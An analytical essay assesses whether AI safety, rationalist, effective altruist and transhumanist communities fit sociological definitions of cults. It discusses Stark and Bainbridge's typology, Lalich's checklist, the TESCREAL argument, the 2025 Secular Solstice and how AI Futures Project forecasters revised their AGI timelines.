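# AI safety and transhumanist communities as "cults": which charges hold up, and what the perception does to policy credibility

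## The communities, their critics and what sociologists mean by a sect

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and advocacy concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. It developed in close contact with transhumanism, the rationalist community and effective altruism. People in the four movements share donors, conferences and vocabulary, and some live together. For more than a decade, critics have called one or all of these movements a cult, and the charge became more prominent once members began to advise legislators and hold senior posts in the AI industry.

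In common speech, "cult" is an insult that implies manipulation and harm. Sociologists of religion use "cult" and "sect" as neutral technical terms, though many now prefer "new religious movement" because "cult" is so widely understood as an insult. Showing that a community is a cult in the sociological sense does not show that it is manipulative, but people often confuse the two meanings in public argument.

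### Four overlapping communities

Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits such as ageing and death, is the oldest of the four. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years inside these circles and is now their most persistent critic, says in Population Balance's *Highway to Hell* that transhumanism's early twentieth-century inventors meant it to replace traditional religion. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s. Organisations came much later, with the Extropy Institute in California around 1990 and the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. Their membership was in the thousands at most, though far more people hold some transhumanist opinion without having joined an organisation.

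The rationalist community grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and is centred in Berkeley, California. According to Kleske's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026), Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, began blogging alongside the economist Robin Hanson in 2006 and opened the forum LessWrong in 2009. His several hundred essays on reasoning, physics and AI, known as the Sequences, are still the reading list for newcomers. The community has since added the Center for Applied Rationality, which has sold four-day workshops for about $3,900, and Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with about 40 bedrooms and space for conferences of up to 500 people.

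No one keeps a membership list of rationalists. According to Kleske, the Bay Area's midwinter ceremony, Secular Solstice, fills a 490-seat hall. More than 8,000 people signed a petition when the *New York Times* was preparing to print the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander. These figures suggest a local core of several hundred people and a readership many times larger, since many of the signatories presumably just admired the blog.

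Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Two hedge-fund analysts started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) describes two organisations that followed in Oxford. Giving What We Can began in 2009 to persuade people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours began in 2011 to advise them on careers. Globaia's timeline of these ideologies dates the movement from the founding of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) quotes the Centre's own claim that, by 2022, "tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries" applied its ideas, which is a much looser criterion than membership.

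AI safety has no agreed founding date. The Singularity Institute was arguably its first organisation, but university and company research began to grow quickly only in the mid-2010s, and Britain opened a state AI safety institute in 2023. By a loose count, the field employed somewhat more than a thousand people full time in 2025. They work in universities, charities, government and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

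Many AI safety researchers belong to none of the other three communities, though no census shows what percentage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the two best-known scientists to warn of human extinction, took up the subject late in long careers in academic computer science. A civil servant who tests models for a government may never have read LessWrong. Members of one community also need not share the beliefs of another. An effective altruist, for example, can accept the arguments about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in EA, makes this complaint against the acronym TESCREAL, under which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat seven ideologies as one bundle. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that many effective altruists, even some who work on AI safety,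 do not think AI will kill everyone.

Some critics know about this variety and discount it. In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) calls everyone outside the Berkeley core "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. Part of the argument is sound, because Yudkowsky did a great deal to start the field and at least one senator still listens to him. But an outsider's independence should count as evidence against the claim, and Gyges treats it as further concealment, so no researcher's career could count against the thesis. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, also puts the whole landscape under one name, "the EA formation". Rao has better reason to do so, because the subject is institutional power, and institutions that share funders and staff can act together even where their members disagree.

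### Church, sect and cult

According to *Field Studies and Religious Movements*, sociologists had distinguished sects from churches by a group's origins, size, members' income, type of leader and teachings, which produced many conflicting definitions. The same group could therefore count as a sect based on its members' income but as a church based on its size.

*Of Churches, Sects, and Cults* (1979), by the American sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, ranks groups by their tension with the surrounding society, from full acceptance of it to full rejection. It takes this scale from an earlier sociologist, Benton Johnson. Churches have low tension. Sects and cults both have high tension but differ in origin. A sect begins as a schism, when its founders leave an existing religious body, usually to restore what they think it has lost. A cult begins as an innovation, with beliefs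 that are new or imported from another culture. The University of Virginia's teaching page *Cult Group Controversies* gives the pair's later, shorter definitions, in which both are "deviant" religious organisations, but sects have traditional beliefs and cults have novel ones. "Deviant" here means only that the group departs from the usual norms. By this definition early Christianity was a cult, and so is a harmless circle of neo-pagans.

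Tension has three parts, which Stark and Bainbridge also used in their book *The Future of Religion* (1985). Difference is how far the members' beliefs and habits depart from everyone else's. Antagonism is the mutual hostility between the group and society. Separation is how much members keep their friendships, marriages and daily business within the group. The three usually rise together, but they need not. A monastery, for example, is highly separate but meets little hostility, while an unpopular political party may meet a great deal even though its members are hardly separate from society.

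They also divided cults into three types, summarised in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, by how much each organises its followers. An audience cult has almost no formal organisation, and its followers read the books and perhaps attend a lecture. A client cult sells or supplies a service, much as a therapist does, and its providers are better organised than its customers. A cult movement tries to meet all of its adherents' spiritual needs. A group can move between the types. Scientology, for example, began with readers of a self-help book and paying clients and became a church.

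One objection to using this scheme here is serious. Stark and Bainbridge defined religion by its supernatural assumptions, and LessWrong's regulars are mostly atheists who expect machines, not gods. Strictly, then, none of the four communities is a sect or a cult in their sense, and the typology applies by analogy only. The analogy is still worth having, because tension and organisation are facts about social life that do not depend on what people believe. (Bainbridge himself knew the territory. He later became a senior fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that transhumanists helped to found.)

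None of the four is a sect, since none broke away from a religious body. Their origins make them closer to cults, most clearly in the case of transhumanism and rationalism. But the great majority of the people involved are an audience. Someone who reads LessWrong or Scott Alexander's newsletter is about as committed as a magazine subscriber. A person who pays $3,900 for a workshop on reasoning, or takes career advice from 80,000 Hours, is a client. The comparison with a movement is plausible for the few hundred people in Berkeley whose housemates, employer, holidays and romantic partners all come from the community. Kleske writes that leaving it means losing a social world. The comparison fits a handful of small offshoots best. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* draws on interviews with ten people associated with such groups, including the research organisation Leverage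 Research and the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths.

Tension varies just as widely. A doctor in Leeds who gives a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets otherwise lives much as her colleagues do. Government scientists who test chatbots for dangerous knowledge have almost no tension with society, because the state employs them to do that work. The Berkeley group houses rank high on difference and fairly high on separation. Antagonism, and with it tension, can rise even when a community has done nothing new, for example when a White House memo names it as a problem.

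### Why scholars distrust checklists

Journalists and worried relatives usually use checklists rather than Stark and Bainbridge. A widely used one is *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, by the sociologist Janja Lalich, which also went before an inquiry by the parliament of Victoria, Australia. Its fifteen items include unquestioning commitment to a leader, punishment of doubt, a special mission to save humanity, an us-versus-them mentality, the use of guilt for control, a preoccupation with recruits and with money, and pressure to cut ties with family. Lalich warns readers that the list is not a "cult scale" or a diagnostic instrument. It has no threshold, so a reader who ticks seven of the fifteen items can't tell whether that is a lot.

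Scholars have further reasons to be cautious about checklists of cult features. The press tends to call any group outside the largest denominations a cult, as *Field Studies and Religious Movements* notes, so the cases people think of when they draw up a list already reflect prejudice against small religions. *Cults and New Religious Movements*, a student reader edited by Lorne Dawson, finds little consensus on what the word covers, partly because those who write about such groups have agendas and partly because the groups vary so much. A list built from the worst cases will include the features that made them merely odd along with those that made them terrible, and will count both equally.

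*What makes something a cult?*, by Travis M., offers some evidence on which criteria matter to people with first-hand experience of a group. It uses data from 1,528 people who completed an online tool from Clearer Thinking, whose founder, Spencer Greenberg, is well known in effective altruist circles. Users score a group from 0 to 4 on each of fifteen criteria and then say, from 0 to 100 per cent, how much of a cult they think it is. The analysis covers those who said they were current or former members of the group they scored. Discouraging outside information was the best single predictor of the overall verdict. Unusual predictions about the future were the weakest, with a correlation of 0.36, followed by unusual practices at 0.41. When the analysts held all the other answers constant, pressure to conform became the strongest predictor, and unusual predictions had no statistically significant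 effect.

If that is right, AI safety's talk of the end of the world, which outsiders mention first, is nearly the least important feature to people who have lived inside a group they suspect of being a cult. But the data are weaker than they look. The users were self-selected, and they gave their overall verdict after answering the fifteen questions, so the questions may have shaped the verdict and inflated the share of variation the model explains, 63 per cent. Current members gave their groups lower cult ratings than former members who had scored the same traits the same way, which is a reason to be wary of any community's assessment of itself. One criterion is also whether outsiders who know of the group view it negatively, so a newspaper campaign against a group can raise its cult score.

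### One movement, one academy and one hospital

Torres published "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult" in December 2025, presenting it as an in-depth examination of how the movement "instantiates" a cult. A sequel, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), describes the conduct behind that verdict. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, persuaded the young Sam Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", which can mean working for a firm one thinks immoral in order to donate the salary. Bankman-Fried later founded a cryptocurrency exchange and is serving 25 years for fraud. Torres writes that leading effective altruists spread stories of his modest habits while he was living in a $35 million penthouse. Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought a mansion near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and most members of the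 movement learned of it because Torres posted about it.

These charges can be restated as four criteria: the group uses good ends to excuse bad means, its leaders live more lavishly than they preach, it spends heavily on recruitment, and it withholds information from its members. All but the leaders' hypocrisy closely resemble items on Lalich's list, so the two lists can be combined.

Effective altruism meets several of these criteria. Its mission is to save humanity, or at least to do more good than anyone else. Current Affairs reports that its founders used "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" as a placeholder name, apparently as a joke. It recruits eagerly, especially at universities. Guilt is common among members, who can always calculate what another donation would have achieved. It does not meet other criteria. No leader tells members whom to marry, and in 2022 its organisations offered cash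 prizes for the best criticism of the movement. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, written anonymously by a member, grants that the movement, like most communities, has some cult-like attributes, but argues that it lacks several defining characteristics of cults.

Cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point live in barracks, wear what the institution prescribes, need permission to leave the post and may not marry before they graduate. Instructors tell them that they are an elite with a duty to the nation. Openly defying a superior is a legal offence. Training prepares cadets to kill on orders, which most would have thought reprehensible a year earlier. From the start of the third year, a cadet who quits may owe the army years of service or the price of the education. Lalich's item on mind-altering practices includes "debilitating work routines", a criterion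 that medical residency also meets. American residents may work 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, with some shifts longer than a day. Their seniors often teach by humiliating them. A resident who walks out usually gives up the specialty.

The military academy matches clearly more items on Lalich's list than effective altruism does, and the residency matches almost as many as effective altruism. The likeness between armies and cults is more than a debating point. Daniella Mestyanek-Young, who grew up in a religious cult and later served in the US Army, discusses both experiences on a Clearer Thinking podcast. Still, hardly anyone wants to call West Point a cult, and one item on Lalich's list explains why: the leader answers to no authority, "unlike, for example, teachers, military commanders" and the clergy of mainstream denominations. A general answers to courts and to Congress,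 and a residency programme answers to an accreditor that can close it. Recruits to both also know the terms before they sign.

Accountability and the freedom to leave therefore matter most. Another defence of the movement, *A hypothesis for why some people mistake EA for a cult*, focuses on leaving. It argues that a group whose members would lose a great deal by leaving can demand more of them while they stay, and that a cult deliberately makes leaving harder, for instance by moving people away and making them drop other relationships. It finds no sign that EA does this. That seems right for the movement at large, but it is less reassuring about Berkeley, where a member's friends, landlord and employer may all belong and leaving is hard even though nobody set out to make it so. The blog series that includes Thing of Things' *The structure of ideological abuse*, whose author has freelanced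 for EA organisations, draws a related distinction between healthy and abusive demanding groups, and a strict monastery can be either.

Torres has the stronger argument on accountability. If members found out about an $18.5 million house from a hostile philosopher, the people who bought it were not answering to them. But the purchase can be given too much weight. Torres calls the house a literal castle. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, itself severe on the movement, identifies it as a fifteenth-century manor house and calculates that the £15 million could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. The calculation uses the movement's own method against it, but treats the full price as lost even though the house can be resold. Poor disclosure by a charity's trustees is a real fault, but universities and churches commit it too, and it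 is usually called bad governance.

### Who says "cult", and why

The accusers share the word "cult" but agree on little else. On the left, Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, describes an "eschatological movement", one about the end of the world, that awaits a Machine God and would spend its money on asteroids and rogue AI rather than on the lives of poor people of colour. A *New York Post* investigation of May 2026, which survives in a reprint, Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), describes a "progressive cult-like movement" that has planted sympathisers in newsrooms. These descriptions can hardly both be accurate. Johnson's also fits poorly with GiveWell's estimate, cited by Olvera, that the giving it directs has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries.

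The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in AI companies, brought the charge into the technology industry's own disputes with his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). It called the worry about AI risk a cult and placed it in a long line of apocalyptic movements. Techdirt reports that he and other accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, also dismiss doubters as "decels" or "doomers", the latter meaning people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, instead lists resemblances to a cult. According to Kleske, these include founding texts, communal houses, conversion experiences, charismatic leaders and an apocalyptic story, and Epstein asks how much more cult-like a movement has to get.

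Former members are harder to place because they have often left over ideas rather than mistreatment. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres describes roughly a decade of academic work promoting longtermism, the offshoot of EA concerned with the far future, before deciding in 2019 that its wide acceptance would be a catastrophe. The interviewee in mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) came to the movement as a teenager through Peter Singer's essay on famine and remembers it being about giving before the long term became its main concern. Quillette, writing from outside the movement, also complains that it has drifted. Parties and churches often hear the same complaint from their old members.

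| Critics | What they mean by the charge | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics scholars and the left | A secular religion of paradise and doom that draws attention from the harm AI does now | Attention and funding for present-day harms; for some, paying readers |
| Accelerationist investors | An irrational fear that would slow useful technology | Lighter regulation of companies they own |
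| Trump allies and the right-wing press | A progressive network, with billionaires behind it, inside newsrooms and government | A weaker political opponent and fewer rules for AI |
| Scholars of religion and chaplains | A likeness in ritual, texts and community, sometimes with no accusation | Readers for their own subject |
| Former members | Wrong ideas, guilt, or bad treatment that they met in person | Vindication, and sometimes income from writing |

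A person's motive for making an argument does not refute it. Torres asks readers of the September essay for 97 more paid subscriptions, but that does not change what the penthouse cost. Defenders have stakes too, since several of those above have worked for effective altruist organisations or belong to the movement. The table does explain why rebutting one critic rarely satisfies the next. Evidence that effective altruists buy mosquito nets answers Johnson but does not address Andreessen's worry about regulation.

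### Three tests for a charge

The cult charge is easier to assess when split into features, such as a belief in catastrophe, deference to a leader or a closed circle of friends. Three tests can then be applied to each feature.

Testing for presence means checking whether the feature exists and which people show it. A practice of forty people in a Berkeley house is very little evidence about a field of a thousand researchers, and even less about tens of thousands of donors.

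The test of comparison is whether a feature is stronger than in similar professions and campaigns. Start-ups demand long hours, climate activists speak of catastrophe, and academics marry one another. West Point shows that a feature can be present to a startling degree and still be ordinary for an institution of its kind. But the comparison has to be with groups that do similar work, so showing that EA controls its members less than an army does would be a weak defence of a charity.

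A feature of a group counts against its reliability if it makes the group's claims less likely to be true. Deference affects people's estimates of what AI will do, but singing in a choir at midwinter doesn't. If a thousand people give a high probability of disaster because they all trust the same man, an outsider has only one opinion to weigh. The same applies to a literature whose authors all depend on one funder. This would matter less if the claims could be checked directly, as astronomers could check a cult's prediction of an asteroid strike by computing the orbit. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the claim that advanced AI will escape human control, so outsiders have to rely more than they would like on how its proponents came to believe it.

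## Beliefs about salvation and catastrophe

People who call these communities a cult usually begin with what members believe about the future. Some members expect technology to abolish death, others expect it to kill everyone, and many think either could happen within their lifetimes. Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance to Christian teaching about the last days well before AI safety had any political influence, and they argued it more carefully than the investors and politicians who took it up later.

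### The religious reading of transhumanism

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses mainly with popular science, especially books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the ancient texts, the faithful live in a corrupt world where the wrong side is winning. God overthrows that world and makes a new one, which the faithful enter in purified bodies. Geraci found the same steps in Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution and computing in place of God.

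For a transhumanist, the corrupt part is the body, which ages, forgets, thinks slowly and dies. The overthrow is the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people start to improve themselves and change becomes too fast to follow. Immortality could then come through uploading, which would copy the structure of a person's brain into a computer where the mind could run indefinitely. People who might die before then can sign up for cryonics, in which a company stores the body in liquid nitrogen in the hope that later technology will revive it. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres, who grew up evangelical, recalls that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" and compares cryonics to the resurrection.

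The comparison with religion even extends to hell. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* retells Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who heard that it might exist and did not help build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the discussion had caused "actual psychological damage". Critics have probably given the basilisk more attention than rationalists did, and Yudkowsky later said he had not thought the argument sound.

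In a 2019 article based on fieldwork online and at transhumanist events, the anthropologist Beth Singler described hope and despair about the same predicted future. She also studied people on Twitter who wrote that they had been "blessed by the algorithm", often because a website had recommended their work. Most of them had no evident link to transhumanism, so religious language about computers is weak evidence of a transhumanist faith. Geraci similarly remarks in *AI Apocalypse?* that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". He adds that there was little money in the fantasy twenty years ago, but the head of an AI company now has a financial incentive to announce that human-level AI is near.

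Transhumanist and religious stories have similar plots, but the similarity proves less than it seems to. A cancer charity also describes a defective body, a coming treatment and a longer life, and people don't consider it a religion. The religious reading fits best where a single event is supposed to solve everything at once, as in Kurzweil's books. It fits poorly with a biologist who wants a drug that slows ageing by a few years, although transhumanists would claim that biologist as one of their own.

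### Openly religious transhumanists and the secular reply

A few transhumanists accept the religious label. Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and then a drug company, started the Terasem movement with her wife, Bina, in the early 2000s. Its creed is that death is optional and God is technological. Members store recordings of their lives and opinions as "mindfiles" and hope software will one day reconstruct them from these files. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose was to worship a godhead based on AI. The church had apparently never held regular services when he closed it at the end of 2020, and he announced a revival in 2023. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in Utah in 2006, starts from the Latter-day Saint teaching that people can become like God, and treats technology as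 one of the means God expects them to use.

These groups are tiny, and their beliefs differ. Levandowski wanted to worship a machine, while the Mormon association added machines to an existing faith. Its members never gave up their religion, which is hard to reconcile with the view that transhumanism works as a replacement for religion.

Secular transhumanists have answered the charge for decades. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, granted in its FAQ that transhumanism may serve some purposes of religion, such as giving people direction. But he argued that transhumanists rely on science and their own efforts rather than the supernatural. Others reply that religious stories also promised flight and sight for the blind, yet aeroplanes and cataract surgery work. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, took the criticism further than most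 of his colleagues, warning them in a 2008 essay that millennial hopes, whether secular or religious, can distort people's judgement of risks and make them passive.

Hughes identified the part of the charge that matters, which is that people who fear death have a motive to believe that rescue is near, whether by Christ or a computer. Critics have long suspected that AI forecasters pick dates just inside their own life expectancy. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 published predictions and found no good evidence for it. They did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and that experts did no better than amateurs. Both men worked in or near the communities, but their results reflect poorly on the forecasters.

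### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres turned the religious reading into a political argument. The letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism (the optimistic Californian transhumanism of the 1990s), singularitarianism (the wish to bring the singularity about), cosmism (the hope of merging with machines and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper in the journal *First Monday* (2024) can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion:

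1. The seven ideologies share so many founders, members, donors and ideas that they form one bundle.
2. Transhumanism, the oldest, grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and the others inherited its habit of ranking people by intelligence.
3. Followers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, to bring utopia, and believe that the same power could bring an apocalypse.
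4. Followers founded, funded or inspired the companies that are trying to build AGI.
5. AGI has no agreed definition or limited purpose, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they would test an ordinary product.

They conclude that a eugenic ideology drives the race to build AGI, and that researchers should build well-defined systems for particular tasks instead.

The fourth premise has good support. Religion News Service quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", and notes that backers associated with effective altruism funded Anthropic early on. The fifth premise is a respectable engineering argument that doesn't depend on the other four. Most of the dispute concerns the first three.

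Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, restates the claim about utopia and apocalypse with approval. On this account, the prospect of apocalypse has not stopped the bundle's members from developing AGI but "animates their quest to develop it first". That describes Anthropic fairly well, since its founders thought a dangerous technology would be safer in their own hands, but not Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop everyone from developing AGI. Because people who share the belief support opposite policies, the belief alone cannot explain the race to develop AGI.

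Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer of *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects to being grouped with Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, Brennan told Religion News Service, while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to give people immortality among the asteroids. Brennan concedes some kinship, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Torres answers the objection by saying that "family disputes can be vicious", and also counts the accelerationists as part of the bundle, though they have no letter in the acronym. Including them makes the first premise very hard to test, because building AGI and campaigning against it then both count as membership.

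Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, complains that the thesis leaves out other strands in the history of AI. He has a point. A year before Julian Huxley's essay made "transhumanism" known, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence. People have wanted to build thinking machines for many reasons, including curiosity and money.

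The second premise relies on inferring a doctrine's present character from its ancestry. Huxley was a eugenicist, but so were Francis Galton, who devised regression, and Ronald Fisher, who did much to create modern statistics, and statisticians use their methods today without sharing their politics. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence that the eugenicists' attitudes survived, and they have some. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and called Black people less intelligent than white people. The email is evidence about Bostrom and the list, but much weaker evidence about someone who tests chatbots for a government in 2026.

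Silva used a language model to analyse 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none focused on it. But the coding scheme put each paper in a single field and counted research on discrimination as ethics, so race is missing from safety papers partly because of how the fields were defined. Race is also rare elsewhere, since by Silva's counts fewer than two papers in a thousand at the machine-learning and language conferences focus on it. The figures show real neglect, but a technical field can neglect race without being influenced by eugenics.

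### Fatalistic, progressive and avertive belief

"Apocalyptic" covers several beliefs that lead people to behave very differently. Fatalists think the end will come whatever people do, so the sensible response is to prepare spiritually or store supplies. Progressive apocalypticism, which scholars more often call progressive millennialism, is the belief that human effort will gradually bring about a perfect age. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik added avertive apocalypticism, the belief that a catastrophe is coming but that human action can prevent it. His examples include Catholic groups who pray to hold off a punishment foretold by the Virgin Mary, and people in the 1950s who believed that visitors from space had warned them against nuclear war.

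Kurzweil and the accelerationists are progressive. The AI safety community is mostly avertive, which is why its members write bills and test models. Few of them are fatalists, though Yudkowsky came close in April 2022, when he advised colleagues to aim for "death with dignity". But by 2025 he had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Some staff at AI companies are both avertive and progressive, and hope to narrowly avoid catastrophe and then reach paradise.

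An essay from the Social Science Research Council lists stages common to religious and secular stories of the end of the world, including a prophecy, a time of trials, a climax in which humanity's survival is at stake, and an intervention. In an avertive story, where catastrophe can be prevented, people have to intervene themselves. Johnson, who would class the rationalists as a religion under any definition broad enough to include Confucianism, overlooks this kind of story. Johnson says the coming of AI is so central to the rationalists' cosmology that avoiding it altogether "appears impossible to them", but Yudkowsky asks people to avoid it, at least for a long time.

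The belief that a catastrophe is coming unless people act to prevent it is also common among people nobody calls religious. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set its Doomsday Clock since 1947 to frighten governments into disarming, and climate campaigners make the same kind of appeal. If a predicted catastrophe does not happen, it is hard to tell whether prevention worked or the warning was wrong. When computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, programmers credited years of repairs, while sceptics concluded that there had never been much danger. If AI causes no catastrophe, its critics and defenders will probably have the same argument.

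### The Secular Solstice of December 2025

The clearest ritual expression of these beliefs is Secular Solstice, which Raymond Arnold, a web developer brought up Catholic, invented in 2011 for 20 people in a New York apartment. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes the Berkeley gathering of 6 December 2025, where a band and a 28-person choir led nearly 500 people through songs and speeches. The chandeliers dimmed a little with each sombre piece. At the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The later songs were more defiant, and the lights came back up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the atomic bomb, and the evening closed with a song about people leaving a dying sun.

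The Bay Solstice was plainly a service, and Arnold, who has called himself a "village priest", probably would not deny it. But he was careful about doctrine. In a notice before the event, *Future Proofing Solstice*, he put his own probability of doom above 50 per cent and warned that "people 'round here disagree a lot". Afterwards, in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), he estimated that fewer than a quarter of those present shared his pessimism. He wrote that organisers should not use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape people's beliefs, promised not to make the theme annual, and offered a refund to anyone who left feeling worse. One attendee replied that the night had been "depression as a service". A few people came to the party afterwards to mock it.

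Whatever Arnold intended, singing about extinction in the dark with 500 people may well have made extinction feel more certain, though nobody measured the audience's beliefs before and after. But control over the group was rather loose, since it included unbelievers and open mockers and its leader handed out feedback forms. The creed was also avertive. In *Little Echo*, Mowshowitz agreed with Arnold that humanity is "not the favorite" but added that "we are not resigned to it", since people could do much to improve the odds.

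### Probabilities of doom

Arnold's 50 per cent is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Stating such a probability is unusual in a religion. Christians seldom give a percentage for the Second Coming, and a figure as low as 15 per cent would suggest doubt. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists some well-known values: "above zero" for Altman, 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky.

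Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters and aviation analysts can work from long records, but no such record exists for extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Averaging many such guesses only produces another guess. This criticism is largely right about precision. Stating a probability can still be useful, because others can see how strongly a person holds a view and notice when that person is inconsistent. But they cannot check whether the person is well calibrated, since there will never be a series of extinctions to compare with the forecasts.

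Some believers have at least staked money on their predictions. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky would not be alive to collect if he turned out to be right.

### How one group revised its dates

Predicted dates are easier to check than probabilities of doom. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the fullest public record of such predictions. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and the world ends or narrowly escapes soon afterwards. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland compiled both men's past forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts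 have changed*. The medians below are the years by which each man thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded | Inferred later from an answer on a forecasting site |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
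| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on test questions |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | A new model of the remaining obstacles |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; a revised model |
| April 2026 | about 18 months earlier than in January | about 18 months earlier than in January | Coding agents improving faster than expected |

Even in April 2025, the team's medians fell later than 2027, which was only their single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether they really thought things would move so fast, answered "sort of no", and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case at about the 80th percentile. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that the group had postponed the end of the world, Lifland objected that the reports compared the old most likely year with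 a new median. He was right about the statistics, but the team should have expected readers to take the year in the title for the prediction.

The group has also graded its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the figure was 70 to 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update also reports that China had not merged its AI projects, contrary to the scenario, and that the leading companies' security was worse than predicted. Kokotajlo was struck that three forecasting methods gave nearly the same date, but the same people had guessed the inputs to all three, and a note concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

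The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as an AI that a company would give up its human researchers to keep. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, and they openly discuss where their model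 went wrong.

These forecasters say what evidence affects their dates, and they revise the dates when that evidence appears. Kokotajlo moved his median later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, both times before any of his dates had passed. A prophet protecting a doctrine normally only postpones the date, and does so after it has passed. Kurzweil, by contrast, has given 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999.

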